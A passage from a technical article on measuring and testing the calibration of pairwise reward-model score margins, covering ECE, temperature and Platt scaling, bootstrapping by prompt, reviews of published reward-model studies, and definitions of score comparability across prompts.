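| 150 | 3.48 | 0.97 | 132 | 0.88 |

The model ranks 665 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, a pairwise accuracy of 66.5%. Accuracy rises from 54% in the bin with the smallest absolute margins to 88% in the bin with the largest, which supports the weakest claim, that larger margins go with higher accuracy. Each bin's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the 8-point rise between the two lowest bins could be partly noise. The 34-point rise across the whole range is too large to be noise alone.

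A second plot shows accuracy against the share of pairs that remain as the tester raises a threshold on the margin.

| Smallest margin kept | Share of pairs kept | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 66.5% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 71.9% |
| 1.73 | 40% | 79.3% |
| 3.48 | 15% | 88.0% |

Dropping pairs at random would leave accuracy at 66.5% on average, so any rise above that level comes from filtering by margin. The plot also shows that the filter has to drop 60% of the pairs to raise accuracy to 79%.

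### Drawing a reliability diagram and measuring the error

For each bin, a reliability diagram plots the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly against the average predicted probability. Calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. In the example, the points are (0.55, 0.54), (0.70, 0.62), (0.85, 0.74) and (0.97, 0.88), all below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident. If each pair is included in both orders, the mirrored points lie above the diagonal, so an overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal.

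Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

= 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.11 + 0.15 × 0.09 = 0.068.

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and N is the total. Confidence and accuracy differ by 6.8 percentage points on average.

The ECE can be low even when the margins are uninformative. Suppose someone replaces every margin with the same number and states 66.5% confidence in all 1,000 rankings. All the pairs fall into one bin, and the stated confidence equals the accuracy of 66.5%, so the ECE is zero.

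The Brier score and the log loss expose this. With p as the stated probability and y as the outcome (1 if the ranking is correct, 0 if not), they are

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log loss = average of −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)].

Lower values are better for both. The last row of the table below shows the constant prediction, and the middle row uses the rescaling described in the next part.

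| Stated probabilities | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From raw margins | 66.5% | 0.068 | 0.215 | 0.631 |
| From margins divided by 1.7 | 66.5% | 0.006 | 0.209 | 0.605 |
| 66.5% for every pair | 66.5% | 0 | 0.223 | 0.638 |

The raw margins have a worse ECE than the constant prediction, but a better Brier score and log loss because they separate more reliable rankings from less reliable ones. In this example, the Brier score is exactly the sum of two parts. The miscalibration part is the weighted average of the squared gaps (0.006), and the remainder (0.209) would stay the same whatever probabilities were assigned to the four bins.

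The log loss depends more heavily on confident mistakes. A wrong ranking has a log loss of 0.80 at a stated confidence of 55% and 3.51 at 97%. The 18 errors in the most confident bin make up 1.8% of the pairs but 10% of the total log loss. A few wrong labels on pairs with large margins can therefore change the total noticeably.

To select training settings, *RewardUQ* first discarded those with an ECE above 0.05, then ranked the rest by a score that combines accuracy and confidence.

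ECE figures from different papers may not measure the same thing. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.18% for one reward model, computed after grouping quality ratings into bad, normal and good. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measures the calibration of a reward model's top choice among four responses. Neither figure is the calibration error of score margins on pairs.

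### Rescaling the margins

Temperature scaling divides every margin by one constant, T, which the tester chooses to minimise the log loss on the fitting half. The margins were too large if T is above 1 and too small if it is below 1. In the example, the best T is 1.7.

| Raw margin | Margin divided by 1.7 | New stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.529 | 0.54 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.622 | 0.62 |
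| 1.73 | 1.02 | 0.735 | 0.74 |
| 3.48 | 2.04 | 0.885 | 0.88 |

ECE falls from 0.068 to about 0.006. Accuracy and the plot of accuracy against the share of pairs kept stay the same, because the division changes neither the signs of the margins nor their order. Similarly, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, temperatures of 2.7 to 9.0 cut the models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The ranking of items by confidence did not change, so the models would still refer the same items to a human first.

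The example fits T and measures ECE on the same pairs, but a real test should measure ECE on the test half. Repeating the random split shows how much the result varies with the split; *Safety-Flag* used 20.

The fitted temperature T also tests raw calibration, which requires T to be 1. With 1,000 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for T in the example runs from about 1.5 to 2.1, so we can reject raw calibration. An interval that included 1 would not prove raw calibration, because the margins could be too large for some pairs and too small for others.

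The log loss has a single minimum at a positive, finite T if the model misranks at least one pair and preferred responses outscore rejected ones on average. If the fitting half contains no misranked pair, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and every stated confidence approaches 100%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* proves a more general version of this result.

Platt scaling fits a slope a and an intercept b, and estimates the probability that the first response is better as σ(a·m + b), where m is its score margin. The slope plays the same role as 1/T, but the intercept needs a justification, because the probabilities for the two responses add up to 100% at every margin only if the intercept is zero. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.5 and the first response scores 1 point higher. The formula gives it an 82% chance of being better. Swapping the two responses changes the margin to −1 and gives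 the other response a 38% chance, so the two chances add up to 120%.

The intercept b also makes the fit useless if every margin is the preferred score minus the rejected score. Every label is then 1, so as b grows without limit, the log loss falls towards zero and every predicted probability approaches 100%. Fitting T alone doesn't have this problem, because a pair contributes the same loss in either order.

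An intercept can be legitimate if the order of the responses carries information. If raters always saw response A first and tended to favour it, b would estimate their bias, and the tester should report it separately from the slope. A tester can also fit an intercept to absolute margins without breaking the swapping rule. But an intercept of 0.4 would then give the higher-scored response a 60% chance of being better even in a near tie, which is hard to defend.

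Peng and colleagues fitted both a slope and an intercept before computing ECE for WildReward, so the ECE they report measures the calibration of the rescaled scores, not the raw scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* applies Platt scaling to the score of a single response instead of a margin, which also requires scores to be comparable across prompts.

A low ECE is weaker evidence when the conversion from margins to probabilities is more flexible. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated reward models with histogram binning, which replaces the stated probability in each bin with the observed share of pairs in which the first response won. Given enough data, this can produce a low ECE even if margins are unrelated to accuracy, because every bin would get roughly the same probability. If the conversion has only one fitted constant, a low ECE also requires the reliability diagram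 to have the right shape.

### Choosing bins and bootstrapping by prompt

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a bin contains 200 pairs, 100 with a stated confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.7, and 100 with a stated confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so it contributes nothing to ECE. Splitting the bin between the two groups would reveal an error of 0.10 in each.

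Narrow bins turn sampling noise into apparent error. If the rescaled probabilities in the example were exactly right, new samples of 1,000 pairs would still have an average ECE of about 0.02 with the four bins and about 0.05 with 20 bins of equal size. The example's ECE of 0.006 is lower than even a perfectly calibrated model would usually achieve with this many pairs, because the example uses tidy numbers. A real test of this size could not confirm such a small error.

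A simulation shows how much ECE to expect from noise alone. The tester draws random labels from the stated probabilities, computes ECE, and repeats this many times. For the raw margins in the example, the simulated ECE averages about 0.02 and rarely exceeds 0.04, so noise does not explain an ECE of 0.068. Reporting ECE for several numbers of bins also helps, as does using bins with equal numbers of pairs if most pairs have large margins. The Brier score and log loss do not require bins.

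To get confidence intervals, the tester should bootstrap by prompt. This means drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs for each drawn prompt, and recomputing every curve and measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each result form its 95% confidence interval. For an interval on T, the tester also refits T each time.

Drawing single pairs instead would treat pairs that share a prompt, and often a response, as independent. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 167 prompts, with about six pairs each, and whether the model ranks a pair correctly has a correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same prompt. The standard error of the accuracy is then 2.4 percentage points, rather than the 1.5 calculated by treating the pairs as independent. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also resample related data together in their tests of gender bias. They resample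 three of their comparisons together because these use the same sentence templates, and they resample whole occupations for averages by occupation.

Testers should be careful with bootstrap intervals for ECE. Resampling adds noise, which inflates ECE, so the bootstrap values tend to be higher than the original estimate. To compare two reward models, testers should use the same resampled prompts for both and compute an interval for the difference in ECE, where much of this bias cancels.

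### Checking for errors that cancel between domains

A reward model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident on some types of prompts and underconfident on others. Suppose its score margins imply 70% confidence on each of 500 coding pairs and 500 chat pairs, and it ranks 60% of the coding pairs and 80% of the chat pairs correctly. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the pooled ECE is zero and the fitted temperature is 1. But to match the accuracy on each type, the coding margins should be divided by 2.1 and the chat margins by 0.6. A developer who accepts every ranking with at least 70% confidence would accept all the coding rankings, 40% of which are wrong.

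Thies and colleagues give a similar example with weather forecasts that state a 30% chance of rain in two situations. If it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, the forecasts are right on average but wrong in each situation.

Work in related fields has found that different datasets or question types can need temperature corrections in opposite directions. *BALAR* (2026), which tests a method for asking clarifying questions before answering, found temperatures above 1 for every model on one dataset and below 1 for every model on another. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fits a separate temperature to each type of question for a model that chooses among fixed options. The existing temperature had to be multiplied by 4.20 (95% interval 3.59 to 4.54) for questions with 11 or more options, but by less than 1 for questions with three to five. A single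 temperature can fail for score margins in the same way, although the models in these papers are not reward models.

A tester should draw a reliability diagram and fit the temperature T separately for each important kind of prompt, such as coding, chat and safety. *RewardUQ* computes its measures within each category of RewardBench before averaging them, which prevents errors from cancelling between categories. Small categories will have wide intervals, so a difference between their temperatures may be noise.

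The accuracy curve needs the same check. If safety pairs have large margins and 90% accuracy, while poetry pairs have small margins and 55% accuracy, accuracy rises with the margin in the pooled data even if it is flat within each category. The margin would then help distinguish safety pairs from poetry pairs, but it wouldn't help find the poetry pairs that the reward model is more likely to get wrong.

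### Why raw margins are not comparable between models

Two reward models can rank every pair identically and still have margins of very different sizes. In an extreme example, Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models pairs of sentences that differed only in whether a pronoun was male or female, and computed the average score difference for each of 60 occupations. The absolute value of this difference averaged 26.975 points for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 points for ArmoRM-8B.

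If score margins were log-odds, a margin of 27 between two sentences that differ by a pronoun would mean odds of more than 500 billion to one, and a margin of 0.002 would mean a probability of 50.05%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the difference of four orders of magnitude between these margins to the models' score scales, not to a difference in bias of that size.

The models rank differently by how often they favour one gender than by raw score margin. Across 240 pairs, Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in about 65% and ArmoRM-8B in about 51%. Skywork-Reward-8B scored the male version higher in about 73%, a more consistent preference than Eurus-RM-7B's. But its average difference by occupation was only 1.253 points, so ranking by raw margins would make Eurus-RM-7B look about 20 times as biased.

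The same problem affects any cutoff on the margin. A rule that drops pairs with margins below 1 might discard almost nothing from one model and everything from another. To compare models, a tester can plot accuracy against the share of pairs kept, which doesn't depend on the scale of each model's scores. The tester can also divide each model's margins by a temperature fitted on the same pairs. If the reliability diagram then follows the diagonal for both models, a rescaled margin of 2 corresponds to about 88% accuracy for either model on similar pairs.

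## What tests of score margins have found in pairwise reward models

To interpret a published calibration error, readers need to know which model produced the margins, where the test pairs came from and whether the testers rescaled the margins first. The clearest check of the Bradley-Terry formula uses raw margins from a conventional pairwise model on pairs held out from the training data. An early RLHF paper includes such a test.

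### Held-out pairs from the training data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested the reward models that the AI company Anthropic built to train a chat assistant. Crowdworkers talked to language models and saw two responses at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful response. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

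To test calibration, the researchers trained on 65% of the comparisons and held out the other 35%, about 49,000. They plotted pairwise accuracy against the score margin m, next to the curve σ(m) that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, without rescaling. A reward model trained and tested only on helpfulness followed the curve closely, and they call such models "very well calibrated". A model trained and tested on both kinds of comparison was slightly underconfident.

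This result supports the strongest of the three claims, that raw margins are calibrated, and it comes from a large test set. It is reported as two curves rather than an ECE, so it can't be compared with later figures. The second curve pools the two tasks, so the underconfidence may come from either task or both. Each conversation supplied about four comparisons, so the held-out pairs are fully independent of the training pairs only if the split kept whole conversations together.

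The labels limit what the curves mean. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. A margin of 2 therefore meant roughly an 88% chance that a crowdworker would prefer the response, not an 88% chance that it was more accurate. The dataset also left out comparisons for which the crowdworker chose the weakest strength of preference. On those comparisons, the same margin would probably predict the crowdworker's choice correctly less often.

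Bai and colleagues wanted calibrated margins because they planned to use the scores as rewards. If margins are calibrated and a trained policy scores 1 point higher than a reference model, people should prefer the policy's response about 73% of the time. The paper also converts score differences to Elo points, a rating unit from chess, at 174 Elo points per score point. That rate (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) is correct only if margins are the log-odds of preference.

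They attach three conditions to this use: the responses should resemble the training data, the users should resemble the crowdworkers, and the scores should stay within the range that the calibration test covered. One of their experiments shows why. They split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy on the scores of one model while tracking the scores of the other. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy a higher average score than the other did. It probably overstated the policy's improvement, because the policy had been trained to raise that model's scores.

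When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. This could happen even with a calibrated model, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores and a calibrated model should make more mistakes at small margins. But they suggest that good responses are also harder to tell apart and rarer in the training data. Plotting accuracy against the margin for high-scoring pairs alone would separate these explanations. If the points stay on σ(m), smaller margins account for the whole drop.

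### New datasets and misleading style

Developers often apply a reward model to data from a different source than its training data. *RewardUQ* tests this situation by training each reward model on one of three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and evaluating it on RewardBench. It starts from general Qwen 3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which their developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million pairs.

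The paper compares four methods that give each score an uncertainty estimate. All of them learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Method | What training changes | Where the uncertainty estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ENS-MLP | 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model | Spread of the 20 scores |
| ENS-LoRA | 8 adapters, small sets of added weights that affect every layer | Spread of the 8 scores |
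| MCD-DPO | A language model trained with DPO, whose response probabilities imply a score | Spread of the scores when random units are switched off, 20 times |
| BAY-LIN | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | Range of weights that fit the data about equally well |

The ECE uses only each method's main score, so it measures the calibration of ordinary score margins. For the three methods that produce several scores, the main score is their average. BAY-LIN is the method most like a conventional pairwise reward model, although it leaves the language model unchanged.

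The choice of method made little difference to calibration. With Qwen 3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on the smallest dataset, UltraFeedback, all four methods had an ECE below 0.10. Most other combinations were also below 0.10.

The methods differed more on the paper's ranking score, which rewards confident correct rankings and penalises confident errors. BAY-LIN had the highest ranking score in most settings but trailed ENS-MLP on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a Skywork model raised pairwise accuracy and helped most when the language model stayed frozen. When started from a general Qwen 3 model, BAY-LIN and ENS-MLP did worse than the two methods that adjust the language model.

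The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 50%, and their high probabilities were slightly overconfident. *RewardUQ* also attributes the small gains from larger models to overconfidence, but that finding concerns the uncertainty estimates, not the margins. In that analysis, a ranking counts as confident if the uncertainty intervals around the two scores don't overlap.

An ECE limit of 0.10 is loose. A model that states 80% confidence on average but ranks only 70% of pairs correctly would reach that limit, and Thies and colleagues give 0.1 as an example of a value above which a model is clearly uncalibrated. *RewardUQ* reports results only for models that met its ECE limit of 0.05 on about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so its results don't show how often an ordinary training run produces calibrated margins.

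The ECE limit was 0.05 on UltraFeedback, but values reached 0.10 on RewardBench. This suggests that calibration got worse on new data, though other causes could contribute. Models chosen for a low ECE on 1,000 pairs will tend to do worse on any fresh sample, even from the same dataset. Averaging the ECE over RewardBench's categories also raises it.

A table that Peng and colleagues present for another purpose gives stronger evidence of miscalibration. It lists the accuracy of ten reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses while keeping their content the same. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a pairwise reward model, ranks 88.9% of the Easy pairs correctly, 71.9% of the Normal pairs and 42.1% of the Hard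 pairs.

An accuracy of 42.1% on Hard pairs means the margins can't be calibrated there, whatever their size. The Bradley-Terry formula always gives the higher-scored response at least a 50% chance of being better, so the average confidence is at least 50% and the ECE is at least 0.079. Temperature scaling can't bring the ECE below that, because dividing the margins by a large constant only moves every confidence towards 50%.

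The true error is probably much larger. Suppose a tester fits a temperature on the Normal pairs so that average confidence matches the 71.9% accuracy. If the margins are about the same size on the other pairs, the model will be underconfident by 17 percentage points on Easy pairs and overconfident by 30 on Hard pairs. RM-Bench's Hard pairs are deliberately misleading, and most real pairs are easier. But a policy that learns to raise its score through style alone would produce pairs like these during training.

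### Picking the best of four responses

Thies and colleagues tested many more models on a different task, RewardBench 2, in which a reward model scores four responses to a prompt, one of them correct. They evaluated the Bradley-Terry models listed on the benchmark's public leaderboard, leaving out two models trained by another method and a category of prompts with several correct responses.

To get probabilities from four scores, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists. It gives response i the following chance of being the best:

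P(i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄)).

Thies and colleagues pooled these probabilities over all prompts and all four positions, sorted them into ten bins and computed the ECE. The ten best-calibrated models also tended to have high accuracy. The ranking of models by ECE agreed most closely, though not perfectly, with their ranking by overall benchmark score. Among the categories, agreement was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a model notices off-topic responses, and weakest for Math and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance come in degrees, so a model's confidence can track the quality of a response, whereas one small error can make a mathematical answer wrong.

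Part of the link between ECE and accuracy is arithmetic. Take a reward model that gives its first choice nearly 100% on every prompt and has accuracy A. Its first choices make up a quarter of the pooled predictions, and the gap there is 1 − A. The other responses make up three quarters. The model gives them nearly 0%, but each is correct in (1 − A)/3 of cases. The ECE is therefore

¼ × (1 − A) + ¾ × (1 − A)/3 = (1 − A)/2.

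A model with 70% accuracy has an ECE of 0.15 and one with 90% accuracy has an ECE of 0.05, although neither model's scores indicate when it might be wrong. At the other extreme, a model whose scores differ only slightly assigns every response a probability of about 25%. Its ECE is close to zero whatever its accuracy, because exactly one response in four is correct.

The differences between categories have a similar weakness. If the models on the leaderboard are closer together in mathematics than in safety, noise will disturb their order more in mathematics and lower the correlation there, even if their confidence is equally informative in both.

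There is a more basic doubt about the formula in the appendix, which divides each raw score by the sum of the four raw scores, without exponentials. A Bradley-Terry score is the logarithm of a strength, so it has to be exponentiated before this division. Thies and colleagues make this point in a footnote about other models. The table shows the results of both versions for one set of scores, and for the same scores with 10 added to each.

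| Scores | Printed formula | With exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0, −1 | 100%, 33%, 0%, −33% | 83%, 11%, 4%, 2% |
| 13, 11, 10, 9 | 30%, 26%, 23%, 21% | 83%, 11%, 4%, 2% |

If the experiments used the printed formula, some of the "probabilities" may have been negative or above 100%. The ECE would also depend on prompt offsets. A model whose scores were far above zero would give every response a probability of about 25% and look well calibrated. In that case, the results would not be evidence about score margins. If the experiments used exponentials, the formula is a misprint and the results stand, subject to the arithmetic above. Anyone relying on them should check the published code first.

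Even with the right formula, ECE on RewardBench 2 doesn't measure margin calibration, because it tests choices among four responses rather than pairs. Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated on pairs without being calibrated on top choices, and the reverse. In their experiments with small ranking datasets, classifiers trained on pairs with Platt scaling gave well-calibrated pairwise probabilities, but converting those probabilities into a Plackett-Luce model gave poorly calibrated results. A reward model with a high ECE on RewardBench 2 could therefore have well-calibrated margins, with the error coming from their conversion into probabilities for a choice among four.

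### Comparisons with ordinal reward models

Ordinal reward models predict a quality grade for a single response. Two papers claim that this makes them better calibrated, but neither cleanly compares them with a conventional pairwise model.

Peng and colleagues tested their ordinal model, WildReward, on the Normal pairs of RM-Bench. They fitted Platt scaling on half of the data. On the other half, the ECE was 2.76% for WildReward and 8.81% for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the only model they compared it with.

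When pairs with score margins below 0.2 were dropped, about half remained, and WildReward ranked 87% of those correctly. The paper doesn't report which of two model sizes was tested. The smaller one ranks 77.0% of all Normal pairs correctly and the larger one 78.4%, so accuracy on the dropped half must have been about 67% or 70%. This is good evidence that accuracy rises with the margin in WildReward. The result doesn't carry over to pairwise models, because their scores have no fixed range, while WildReward's run from 1 to 4. The paper also has no curve of accuracy against margin for ArmoRM.

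ArmoRM is also a doubtful stand-in for pairwise reward models, although Peng and colleagues group it with models that developers typically train on preference pairs. Its developers first trained it to predict absolute ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness, and then used preference pairs to learn how much weight to give each quality. Its ECE is therefore weak evidence about the calibration of models trained on pairs alone.

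The size of the gap may partly reflect the fitting procedure. Peng and colleagues don't say whether ArmoRM got its own slope and intercept. It would need them because its scores lie very close together. In the gender test by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, they differed by only 0.002 points on average. If its margins on RM-Bench are also tiny next to WildReward's, the slope and intercept fitted for WildReward would give almost every ArmoRM pair the same confidence, the one WildReward has at a margin near zero. If that confidence were between 60% and 65%, ArmoRM's accuracy of 71.5% would produce an ECE between 6.5% and 11.5%, even if its margins predicted its mistakes well. If ArmoRM did have its own fit, an ECE of 8.81% would be a more serious fault, because fitting two constants had not corrected it.

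How Peng and colleagues split the data also matters, though less. RM-Bench has several versions of each response, so one prompt supplies several pairs, and they don't say whether they kept those pairs in the same half. If they didn't, the overlap could make the ECE look too low for both models, but only slightly, because only two constants were fitted. If the test half contained 2,000 pairs in ten equally full bins, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 2% on average. WildReward's ECE of 2.76% is close to that, so after rescaling the model may have almost no real calibration error on these pairs.

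*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a larger gap, with an ECE of 26.72% for the baseline, 10.62% for the paper's ordinal model and 5.18% for a version also trained on labels of good, normal and bad quality. The baseline is a general language model, not a pairwise reward model, so the comparison suggests that training a model to grade responses improves the calibration of its grades, as one would expect.

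The paper's abstract describes the scores of conventional reward models as uncalibrated and relative. This description agrees with the theory for score levels, though these figures don't test it. For score margins, the curves from Bai and colleagues contradict it. The paper compares its models with a pairwise one only on accuracy. Its 32-billion-parameter ordinal model averages 68.5% on three benchmarks, against 64.3% for DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, but a more accurate model can still have badly calibrated margins.

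### Overfitting, label noise and distribution shift

The training loss makes overfitting a possible cause of overconfidence, since a model that sees the same pairs repeatedly can inflate its margins without ranking new pairs any better. There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Bai and colleagues typically trained for one pass through the data, so the model saw each pair only once, and its margins were calibrated or slightly too small. The smaller models in *RewardUQ* were slightly overconfident on RewardBench, but they were also trained for a single pass, so memorised pairs are unlikely to be the reason.

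*RewardUQ* suggests overfitting in only one configuration, where the error in ENS-MLP's uncertainty bounds rose sharply with the largest Qwen 3 model. That result does not measure error in the margins themselves. A developer can test for overfitting with little compute by fitting the temperature on held-out pairs from the training dataset after each training pass. If the temperature rises from 1.0 to 1.5, for example, while accuracy stays flat, further training is only making the margins larger.

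Label noise doesn't cause overconfidence by itself. Suppose one response in each pair is clearly better, but raters choose the wrong one 20% of the time. A model trained on these labels should learn a margin of about 1.4, which implies an 80% chance that a rater picks the better response. That matches new labels with the same error rate, so the model will look overconfident only if the test labels are noisier than the training labels. The results of Bai and colleagues fit this account. Their crowdworkers' labels often conflicted with the researchers' own judgements, but the margins matched new labels from the same crowdworkers.

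The evidence for distribution shift is better. The RM-Bench results come closest to a controlled experiment because only the style of the responses changes, while the prompts and content stay the same. This change lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 88.9% to 42.1%. The split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues also supports distribution shift. Its two reward models were trained on the same kind of data, and their scores agreed at first but diverged as training changed the policy's responses.

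Another of their results shows how easy it is to confuse a shift in the responses with a change in the labels. On a set of comparisons written by people, their reward model scored the better response higher 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each time scoring a polished, misleading answer above an honest but unhelpful one. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The better response was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a detailed explanation with errors.

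Bai and colleagues suggest that the human-written answers were unlike anything in the training data, which contained only responses from language models. But the crowdworkers were not expected to check facts carefully, so many of them might have chosen the misleading answer too. If so, the reward model predicted their preferences correctly and failed only because the test used a different standard.

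Three small test sets would separate these causes. Held-out pairs from the training data, with their original labels, would show any error due to overfitting. The same pairs relabelled by new raters would show the effect of a different standard, and new responses labelled by the original raters would show the effect of distribution shift. A few hundred pairs in each set would be enough to detect large differences in the fitted temperature.

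### What a developer can assume about a conventional model

Bradley-Terry training can produce raw margins that give accurate probabilities. The helpfulness model of Bai and colleagues had such margins when tested on tens of thousands of held-out pairs.

Anthropic's result may not hold for public reward models, because it comes from one group of crowdworkers, one training recipe and test pairs drawn from the training data. Public models are trained on other mixtures of data, and some, such as Eurus-RM-7B, have margins far too large to be log-odds. Without measuring the temperature on pairs from the intended use, a developer has no reason to read a margin of 2 as an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

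The weaker claim, that accuracy rises with the margin, is a safer starting assumption on familiar data. The curves from Bai and colleagues support it for pairwise models. It could fail on pairs like the Hard ones in RM-Bench. If misleading style produces the large margins, the model may be wrong most often when its margin is largest, and dropping pairs with small margins would remove the better rankings. A developer who filters by margin should plot accuracy against margin for pairs in which the longer or more heavily formatted response is the worse one.

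It is still unclear whether ordinal training gives better-calibrated margins than pairwise training. WildReward had a lower ECE, after rescaling, than one model with mixed training, and the other ordinal model had a lower ECE than a general language model. A fair comparison would start both kinds of reward model from the same language model and train them on the same responses, using grades for one and pairs derived from those grades for the other. Each model would get its own fitted temperature, and the log loss on held-out pairs would show which model's margins better predict its mistakes.

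## How to define and test comparability across prompts

Tests of score margins cannot detect prompt offsets, so a developer who compares scores across prompts needs a separate test. The right test depends on what the developer means by "comparable".

### Four meanings of comparability

| Meaning | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Pooled ranking | Good responses usually outscore bad ones when responses to all prompts are mixed |
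| Equal error rates | One threshold rejects the same share of good responses, and accepts the same share of bad ones, on every kind of prompt |
| Equal probability | Responses with the same score are equally likely to be acceptable, whatever the prompt |
| Meaningful averages | Differences in average score between prompts match differences in average quality |

Pooled AUC is the probability that a random good response outscores a random bad one when both are drawn from all prompts. Peng and colleagues want one threshold to work for every query, but they test for this with pooled AUC, which can stay high while the threshold fails on a minority of prompts. Suppose a reward model's pooled AUC is 0.95 until a software error adds 100 points to every score on a random tenth of the prompts. In 82% of good-bad pairs, the error affects both responses or neither, so the AUC on those pairs is still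 0.95. It affects only the good response in another 9% and only the bad response in the remaining 9%, and the affected response always scores higher. The pooled AUC falls only to 0.87, but the old threshold now accepts every bad response to the affected prompts.

Equal error rates and equal probability also conflict. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% good responses, and half are hard, with 10%. A scorer gives 1 to responses that pass a check and 0 to those that fail. On both kinds of prompt, 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones pass.

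| Per 100 responses | Good and passed | Bad and passed | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Hard prompts | 8 | 18 | 31% |

The error rates are equal, but a score of 1 means a different probability on each kind of prompt. To make equal scores mean equal probabilities, the scorer must account for difficulty. On an easy prompt, a pass then scores 0.97 and a fail scores 0.69. On a hard prompt, a pass scores 0.31 and a fail scores 0.03. These probabilities are correct, but a threshold of 0.5 now accepts every response to an easy prompt and rejects every response to a hard one.

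Scores can have both properties only if all kinds of prompt have the same share of good responses or the scorer makes no mistakes. Otherwise, converting scores that have one property into scores that have the other requires a prompt offset. The odds of a good response are 9 to 1 on easy prompts and 1 to 9 on hard ones, so on a log-odds scale the easy prompts need 4.4 more points than the hard ones. Whether a prompt offset is an error or a requirement depends on the meaning of comparability.

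The choice of definition depends on the use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* names routing and safety gating (blocking responses that may be unsafe) as uses that need a real probability. A developer who filters training data may care more about equal error rates, because a filter based on probability would discard most of the good responses to hard prompts.

A scorer's averages must also be meaningful. The check-only scorer averages 0.74 on easy prompts and 0.26 on hard ones, which is the right order, but the gap of 0.48 is smaller than the true gap of 0.80. A scorer could also get every prompt's average right while ranking the responses to each prompt in reverse order.

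### Whether a poem and a proof share a quality scale

All four meanings assume that "good" can apply to responses to different prompts. A poem and a proof share little that can be measured directly, so a common scale has to come from a label.

User acceptance is the most general candidate, since we can ask whether any response would satisfy the person who requested it. But standards differ between users. A student may accept a proof that a mathematician would reject, and Peng and colleagues found users objecting when a language model correctly refused a sensitive request. Acceptance is also hard to observe. In Peng and colleagues' sample of 10,000 exchanges, about 82% of users' next messages contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive, so labels inferred from conversations cover a small and unusual share of responses.

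Correctness has a clearer meaning. A valid proof and a working program are both correct, and software can often check them. But a poem can't be correct in this sense, so a test based on correctness doesn't cover poems.

A rating rubric, such as a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, covers both score margins and comparability across prompts. It must specify whether raters should judge a response against an ideal answer or against what was achievable. Partial progress on an unsolved problem might earn a 1 by the first standard and a 4 by the second. Raters may also grade responses relative to others they have seen for the same prompt, which removes differences between prompts from the labels.

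Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for 24% of the variance in helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer's training data, but only 2% in HelpSteer2's. For complexity ratings, the figures are 68% and 64%. The datasets differ in their responses, raters and rating procedure, and the researchers could not determine which of these caused the gap in helpfulness. A reward model whose average score for each prompt tracks HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings could therefore look wrong on HelpSteer2, although both sets of labels are called helpfulness.

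A claim that scores are comparable across prompts should name the label it relies on, as in "comparable with respect to user acceptance". If no label suits both poems and proofs, a developer can avoid comparing their scores by keeping a fixed number of responses per prompt.

### How offsets lower pooled AUC

To see how much offsets can reduce comparability across prompts, suppose every prompt has the same share of good responses, and good responses score d points higher than bad ones on average. Each score also has normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, and each prompt has a normally distributed offset with standard deviation t that is independent of quality.

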